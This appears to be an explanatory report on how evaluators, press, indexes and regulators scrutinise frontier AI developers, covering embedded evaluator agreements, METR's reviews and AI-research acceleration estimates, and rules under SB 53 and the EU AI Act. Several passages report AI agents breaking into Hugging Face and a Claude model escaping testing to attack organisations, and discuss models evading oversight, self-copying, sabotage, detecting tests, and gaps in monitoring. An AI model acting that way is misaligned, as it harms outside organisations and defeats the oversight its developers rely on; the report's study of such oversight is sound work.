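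A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out most of the terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own agreement in more detail.

| Evaluator | People and time | What they can examine | Contact with employees | Redactions and other limits on publication | Money and independence |
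|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; ongoing | Internal tools and systems | Interviewed about 15 staff for its November assessment | Anthropic can redact non-public information; it has no veto over METR's conclusions | No payment; free use of models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people; four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Earlier joint research with OpenAI |
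| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents | No interviews in its published terms | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models | No payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | First, the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including checkpoints and monitoring records | — | — | Accepts no funding from AI companies |
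| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models, mainly during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Plans to publish findings as the work progresses | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |

Goodfire's role differs most from the others. It specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is doing it as a supplier rather than an inspector.

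An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows Apollo to publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistake or rumour published as a finding. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. It can also explain the conditions of its work in general, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

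Transluce has a similar right. It can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to offset. Those models prompt much of the current concern, and Transluce will examine at least one. However, the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to the committee.

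Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI fully meets the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions. The letter would limit redactions to a short list of critical interests, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November reports. Transluce accepted a similarly broad right for OpenAI, as well as the ban on certain results.

### "Employee-like access" at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. He did so after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed the field and Anthropic committed to a similar programme. When OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November, many AI safety researchers told NPR that the terms fell far short of his promise.

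Von Arx complained mainly that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. She asked people to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations yet existed and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that evaluators could ask to talk to employees not on the approved list and could get formal statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

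OpenAI has reasonable grounds for some of these limits. Slack messages can contain personal information and legal advice, and most employees cannot read everything a company stores either. But Altman himself made the comparison with employees, and Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to theirs. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

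EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. OpenAI could still widen access, since the pilot runs for four months and Transluce expects a broader second assessment in early 2027.

The approved list matters most to an employee with a concern. If someone who is not on it approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI would then know that this person wanted to speak to an evaluator, which the employee may want to keep from the company. Staff may be especially cautious because one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn says the company cited his contact with METR, although OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns.

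California's AI safety law does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom covered employees can safely report a catastrophic danger. A company could solve this by naming its evaluators as approved recipients of safety concerns and promising in writing not to ask who had spoken to them.

### What METR's reviews found in 2026

METR had been examining companies from the inside for months before the September promises. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the risk that agents might operate without the company's authorisation. The companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

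METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports. For its March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed Anthropic's decisions about what to remove. This gives the public some protection against a company hiding awkward evidence by calling it confidential, because an outsider has seen both versions.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the way it framed the questions and the difficulty people have in judging such things accurately. A finding like this gives readers reason to put less weight on a company's conclusion, though the conclusion may still be correct.

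According to METR's *Updates*, METR set out on 28 July what outside investigators would need to ask after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, and what access they would need. It published its report on the attack on 26 August, describing its methods but withholding its prompts and code. Cotra thinks an attentive reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. That is a high standard for an investigation inside a private company. Apollo cites the attack in its case for embedded evaluators, and traces the problem to a much earlier stage of development than outside testers usually see. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony in September on the attack and on similar patterns across the industry.

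METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, though mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

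The two organisations therefore agreed on the rating but not on what supported it. Safeguards that keep the risk low may continue to do so with the next model, but if the risk is low only because the model cannot do much damage, a more capable model may not be as safe. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than readers could tell from the public evidence.

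An exercise by METR also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's most ambitious review of the year tested a claim in Anthropic's public August risk report that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Faster research leaves a company less time to find a dangerous ability before it has an even more capable model.

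The private version of the report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but it suggests a larger margin. METR pointed out that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

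METR then made its own estimate. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined test scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not request or receive direct access to the unreleased models.

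METR learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff. These internal dates were especially useful because they let METR place models the company never released on the same timeline as public ones. An outsider who used only launch dates would miss those models and date others too late.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose in two periods:

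acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

The result was about 1.9, meaning that scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounted only for uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, it got results between 1.1 and 2.9.

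The estimated acceleration depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, comparing recent progress with that period exaggerates the acceleration. In the invented example, if the company's normal pace had been 13.5 points a year, a gain of 19 would be only 1.4 times as fast. METR's actual estimate was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that the company may tune its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

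The interviews and polls showed why acceleration is hard to measure by asking people. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher may write code 12 times faster and still have to wait for a training run to finish, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

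Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. He cautions that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

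Readers can follow METR's argument but cannot check all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and tell readers where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the benchmark analysis supports anything from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old rate, and that METR settled on twice the old rate partly because of evidence they cannot see. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

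Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to make faster progress would worsen the problem METR was studying. But the information is also commercially valuable, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions Anthropic would have made for safety alone. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is now Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A second evaluator or a government agency could read the hidden evidence and publish only whether it reached the same estimate.

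METR applied these findings to Anthropic's risk report in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered.

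### How much of a check evaluators can be

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is true of the present arrangements. A bank cannot send its supervisor away after a critical report, whereas an AI company can let an agreement expire and invite a friendlier evaluator. The company may not need to replace its evaluators if they soften their criticism to be invited back.

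METR's published work provides some evidence against that last suspicion. After METR's critical review in May, Anthropic gave it more access, and METR criticised the company again in October and November. A company that ended the relationship now would also attract suspicion. But this protection depends on public attention, and it is weaker for evaluators less well known than METR.

Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Accountants who audit a company face stricter rules on personal relationships. METR's finances are more reassuring, because it depends mainly on donations, refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, and has never accepted funding from the companies themselves. In August it announced that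 it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. However, the companies it evaluates give it large amounts of free computing, which saves it money and which they could withdraw.

The shortage of qualified people may be harder to fix than the shortage of money. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff besides its leaders. Six METR employees work inside Anthropic, and METR also plans two assessments at OpenAI. The people best able to understand a frontier company's systems are often those who have worked at one, so stricter rules on independence would leave even fewer qualified evaluators. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If only a few organisations can do the work and the same one reviews several companies, any mistake in its methods will affect every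 company it reviews.

Adding evaluators would also give more people access to secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its public systems in May. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. It still regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. This risk gives companies a reason to keep evaluators on company equipment and screen their staff, but not to keep the evaluators' conclusions from the public.

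Cotra argues that publishing evidence lets companies learn from one another's safety work, which they can rarely discuss privately for legal and social reasons. It also lets scientists who gain nothing from faster AI development help set standards. And it helps readers judge the evaluators, because without the evidence they can't tell whether a finding of low risk came from careful work or leniency.

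Companies do not have to act on an evaluator's finding, even a well-supported one. When METR concluded that Anthropic might have crossed its early warning threshold, Anthropic was free to disagree and continue. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing models. So far, the clearest change to follow an evaluator's finding is OpenAI's extended monitoring, which did not require the company to give up a launch.

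A company could give the findings more force, without waiting for the law to require audits, by promising in advance to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date or to keep a model out of internal use until it had done so. OpenAI has taken a small step like this with Transluce, whose full report will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The board could then act on the report, but customers would already have any model launched before the report was ready.

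## What press reports, public ratings and published audits change

Unlike the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, most outsiders who examine AI companies never get inside one. Journalists, campaign groups and academics work from interviews, published documents and products that anyone can buy, and they cannot order a company to do anything. Even so, companies have published documents, corrected products and occasionally withdrawn products after these outsiders criticized them. There is good evidence that publicity leads companies to disclose more, and in one well-measured case it probably improved products. There is much less evidence that it changes decisions about releasing a model.

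### How publicity becomes pressure

When someone publishes a finding, such as an error rate, a leaked memo or a failing grade, customers may look at a competitor's product, employees may question their managers, investors may worry about lawsuits, and politicians may demand answers. The company weighs the likely damage from these reactions against the money and effort needed to fix the problem. "Creating reputational pressure" is a stated aim of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices.

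Companies respond to outside pressure most readily when the change requires little work or money. A few employees can write a missing document in a few weeks. Correcting a product takes engineering work, though it may also increase sales. Delaying or cancelling a release can cost months of income.

The cases in earlier sections mostly fit this pattern. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after the dispute over its exit agreements, and Microsoft blocked some image requests within days of CNBC's report on Shane Jones's complaint. Cases where a developer changed a release decision are rarer and harder to interpret. OpenAI shelved its erotica feature after critical press reports, but it had other reasons to stop. It is too soon to judge the effect of Axios's November 2026 report on employees' fears about unreleased models.

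A company may have planned a change before the criticism appeared, so the timing alone proves little. Comparing the companies that critics named with similar companies they did not name helps show whether the criticism had an effect. Researchers have done this for facial analysis software.

### The face-analysis audits of 2017 and 2018

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who later led Google's Ethical AI team, tested three commercial services that classified the person in a photograph as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). They tested the services on photographs of members of parliaments, chosen so that nearly half showed women and nearly half people with darker skin. All three services made the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

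The researchers sent their paper, *Gender Shades*, to the three companies in December 2017 without naming them in the text. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies in February 2018. All three released new versions within seven months of receiving the paper.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) also covers two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a service's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

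| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

The audit probably caused at least part of the named companies' improvement. They improved most where it had found the biggest problem: their error rates for women with darker skin fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, while those for men with lighter skin, already very low, hardly changed. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions. If the whole industry had been fixing the problem at the same speed, Amazon and Kairos should have had smaller gaps than they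 did by August 2018.

The comparison is weaker than a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse starting point. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first audit, so it had felt some of the pressure. And the named companies may have improved more on this type of photograph than on others. The researchers had not shared their collection, but a company could have rebuilt it from the information in their paper.

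Progress on this test also did not guarantee progress elsewhere. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later examined 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that they wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm. When IBM tried to collect more varied faces, it used photographs from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

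Two years after the first audit became public, three companies made changes that were closer to a release decision. In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let the police use its product until Congress had passed a law. Campaigners had repeatedly cited the audit, but the companies acted during nationwide protests for racial equality, which probably mattered more.

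The case is an imperfect guide to general-purpose models. These services gave one of two answers, the researchers knew which was right, and anyone could buy access to test them. Correcting the fault also made the products more accurate overall, so the companies had a commercial reason to do it. A general-purpose model does thousands of tasks, may detect that it is being tested, and may be running inside the company where outside auditors cannot reach it. The case suggests that naming companies can get a measurable fault fixed, but we cannot infer from it whether publicity would persuade a company to give up a profitable launch when experts disagree about the danger.

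### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it promoted as the leader on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no model card, the document that normally reports a model's tests, limits and risks. Within days, it offered the model to all free Gemini users.

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, identified three sets of voluntary promises by Google that seemed to apply. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports, including safety tests, on major public models more powerful than the existing state of the art. In October 2023 it accepted a G7 code of conduct that called for public reporting of what advanced systems can and cannot do. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain how any outsiders,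 such as governments, took part in them.

Google answered that the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model left this stage. Google published its documents over the following months:

| Date in 2025 | What Google published |
|---|---|
| 16 April | A short model card with a brief section on safety |
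| 28 April | A 17-page document with the results of specific tests, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them |
| Late June | A longer report |

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the first April card "meager". He wrote on X that Google might not have finished its tests, or might have adopted a policy of holding back results until every user had the model, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had broken its promises. The 28 April document reported that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking but had not reached a dangerous level.

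On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter released by the campaign group PauseAI UK. Google then told TIME that the outside testers had included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google had also given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute, but only after the release.

In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI makes two charges against Google. It claims that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, because the first report came three weeks late and mentioned no outside tests. It also claims that Google committed an explicit breach by saying nothing about government testers.

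Google's strongest defence is that the promises, as the critics quote them, set no deadline, and that it eventually published the tests and named the testers. The "experimental" label is a poor defence, because Google had offered the model to everyone who used Gemini. A late report is also much less useful, because customers have already started using the model by the time they can read about its risks.

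The criticism probably led Google to disclose more, but it is hard to say how much, because Google had told Fortune on 2 April, a week before the first article appeared, that a model card was on its way. The clearest effect was that Google named the testers in August, after reporters had asked for the names in April. Nothing suggests that Google changed the model or restricted access to it in response.

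### How two public indexes score companies

An index compares many companies at regular intervals, whereas a press campaign usually concerns one model. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff gathered documents, news reports and benchmark results available by 3 June and sent a survey to nine companies. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

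Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and could give each indicator as much weight as they liked. They used the American grading scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the results for the six areas.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities award a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it makes public. Thirty-four concern the data, labour and computing used to build a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

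*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers collected the evidence for the other six, including Anthropic. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then challenge their scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

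| Company | Safety grade, winter 2025 | Safety grade, summer 2026 | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | −5 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | −14 |
| Google | C | C (2.01) | −6 |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | −29 |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not graded | Not scored in 2025 |

Anthropic has come first in the safety index since the first edition in 2024, when it got a C and Meta failed, according to an article in IEEE Spectrum, *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. In 2026, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people, and none got more than a D+. Small changes in grade deserve little attention. OpenAI, for example, fell from C+ to C with a score only 0.02 below the boundary.

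The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall is partly due to a harder test. Of the 100 indicators used in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The researchers could separate the two causes more clearly by publishing each year's average for the nine unchanged indicators, although nine indicators would give only a rough picture.

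The transparency index has also prompted new disclosures. In 2024, companies published previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, some described for the first time how they protect their models' weights from theft. These disclosures are better evidence of the index's effect than a rising score, because the researchers can identify the specific facts that companies released during the exercise.

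### Safer conduct or better paperwork?

A high transparency score shows that a company has explained its practices, whether or not they are safe. A company can earn some points by saying that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it. Disclosure still helps customers and researchers find problems, but someone has to read the documents and act on them.

The safety index also tries to judge conduct, using benchmark results, past incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. The reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, for instance, but they criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic and did not give it a good grade. Yet the institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also struggles to tell a company with poor safety practices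 from one that merely says little about them.

Events soon after the July edition offer a rough check on its value. OpenAI had ranked first for risk assessment because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with outside testers. Later that month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. However, its grade had been only a C+, and the reviewers had identified a real weakness when they advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its models were widely used internally, not afterwards. OpenAI did require Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, but the break-in gave it a much stronger reason to do so than a grade did.

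A single average can also hide an important change. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment between the two latest editions but kept its C+ and first place. The reviewers criticised the withdrawal and similar retreats by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but Anthropic's withdrawal was a small part of the evidence behind its overall grade. Readers who care most about such promises will learn more from the reviewers' comments than from the ranking.

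Researchers might eventually test whether companies with higher grades later have fewer serious incidents, but nine companies and four editions are too few for that now. The count would also depend on which incidents companies choose to disclose, so the company that discloses the least could appear the safest.

### The limits of public pressure

Companies that disclose more give their critics more material to criticize. Google faced a letter from parliamentarians over a late report, while xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which was released that July. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

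Fear of lawsuits also discourages disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published capability test results, but only four tested for risks before release and published those results with the model. They suggest that good capability results attract customers, while evidence of risk could be used against a company in court. Raters can reduce this problem by counting nondisclosure as a failure and giving companies credit for admitting faults, but journalists will usually find an admitted fault more newsworthy than a missing disclosure.

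Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues infer that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before signing a contract.

Companies can also decline to take part. The share of companies that agreed to submit a transparency report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Microsoft, one of the largest AI companies, was among those that refused, and the researchers did not score it. The safety index does not currently cover Microsoft either.

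Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, is more hopeful. He told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that wider participation showed the companies cared. Five companies answered the survey in 2026, more than in the earliest editions but the same number as in winter 2025. Tegmark is promoting his own project, and outsiders cannot check what the companies discuss internally.

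Companies can dismiss a rating by questioning the raters. Axios noted that several members of the safety index's panel are prominent advocates of strong action against AI risks. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safeguards. The objection is fair for some indicators, but it does not excuse Mistral for publishing no safety framework. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a more sceptical panel would have ranked the companies differently.

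Public attention also fades before most companies change. Raji and Buolamwini could measure the effect of the first face-analysis audit because they repeated it 15 months later on the same task. Few critics of a general-purpose model can repeat their tests this way, since the company may have replaced the model by then. The parliamentarians' letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro came five months after the release, when it could only affect how Google handled its next model. Wan and colleagues do not expect market pressure to make companies disclose more about several of the subjects they now keep most secret, including training data and computing power, and suggest that governments consider requiring disclosure.

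## What regulators and courts can require

A company cannot lawfully ignore a valid subpoena (an official demand for documents or testimony), though it can decline to answer a journalist or let an evaluator's contract lapse. Outsiders need legal authority to compel evidence, order a company to change a product, fine it or stop a release. By early December 2026, American and European officials had demanded evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI about models that attacked outside organisations, but had not announced a fine against either company. Neither the United States nor the European Union generally requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model.

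### Publication duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The law also applies to models that the public cannot use, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The company must also review whether its safeguards are adequate when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally. An employee who thinks colleagues are adopting a model too quickly can point to that duty, but cannot use it to delay the model.

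California law requires developers to publish a transparency report on a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions by the time they release it. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role outside evaluators played. A large developer that published this report three weeks after launch, as Google did with its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be breaking the law.

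A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The time starts when the company discovers the incident, so poor monitoring can postpone the deadline. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, which the attack on Hugging Face did not. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

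The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold, and far less for the largest developers. Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. This is a bigger weakness than the size of the fines, because a company that promises little can easily comply.

New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues, but the state's attorney general cannot sue under it until 1 January 2027.

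### The EU AI Act and the dispute over research

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A Code of Practice, written with extensive input from AI companies, explains how to comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta declined when the code came out in July 2025, so it must show in another way that it follows the rules.

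Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must tell the European Commission's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop, supervise or test other models. They must consider whether the model could automate AI research, and they must guard against it copying itself outside the company or sabotaging the company's work. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

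The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test models, and it can require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model in the EU or withdraw it. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's penalty.

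OpenAI and Anthropic are the first companies to face these powers, OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic, whose Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

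Legal experts question whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models were under test. But it also requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks from *developing* them, a requirement that would mean little if everything before launch were exempt. Stanciuc's article reports a similar argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission loses that argument, it may have to wait until a model is on sale before using its strongest powers, which would be too late to prevent attacks like these.

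### What a regulator would learn about internal models

To fill gaps in Californian and European rules, Delaney and colleagues propose a standard report on companies' internal use of their own AI models. It would cover two dangers: a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses one. For each, the company would report on means, motive and opportunity. For a misbehaving model, the means include its skill at software engineering and at reasoning covertly. Evidence of motive comes from records of past misbehaviour and "honeypot" tests, which give a model an apparent chance to break the rules. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and how well the company monitors it.

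A regulator would need all three, because a very capable model with few permissions may be safer than a weaker one that can change the company's training code. An honest report before July 2026 would also have revealed the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of training and testing.

Charnock and colleagues propose a similar set of disclosures and consider which of them a company could safely publish. The table combines the two proposals.

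| Subject | What the regulator would receive | What the public would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Test scores for each major internal update, or at least every 90 days; how much computing power internal models use | Test scores and broad trends, some of them after a delay |
| Use | The training systems a model works on and how long it works without human direction | A general list of tasks, such as writing code |
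| Safeguards | How the company monitors its models, and how it has tried to defeat its own monitoring | A summary |
| Misuse by staff | Who has access, how the company vets them, and records of security violations | Little, because details could help a malicious employee |

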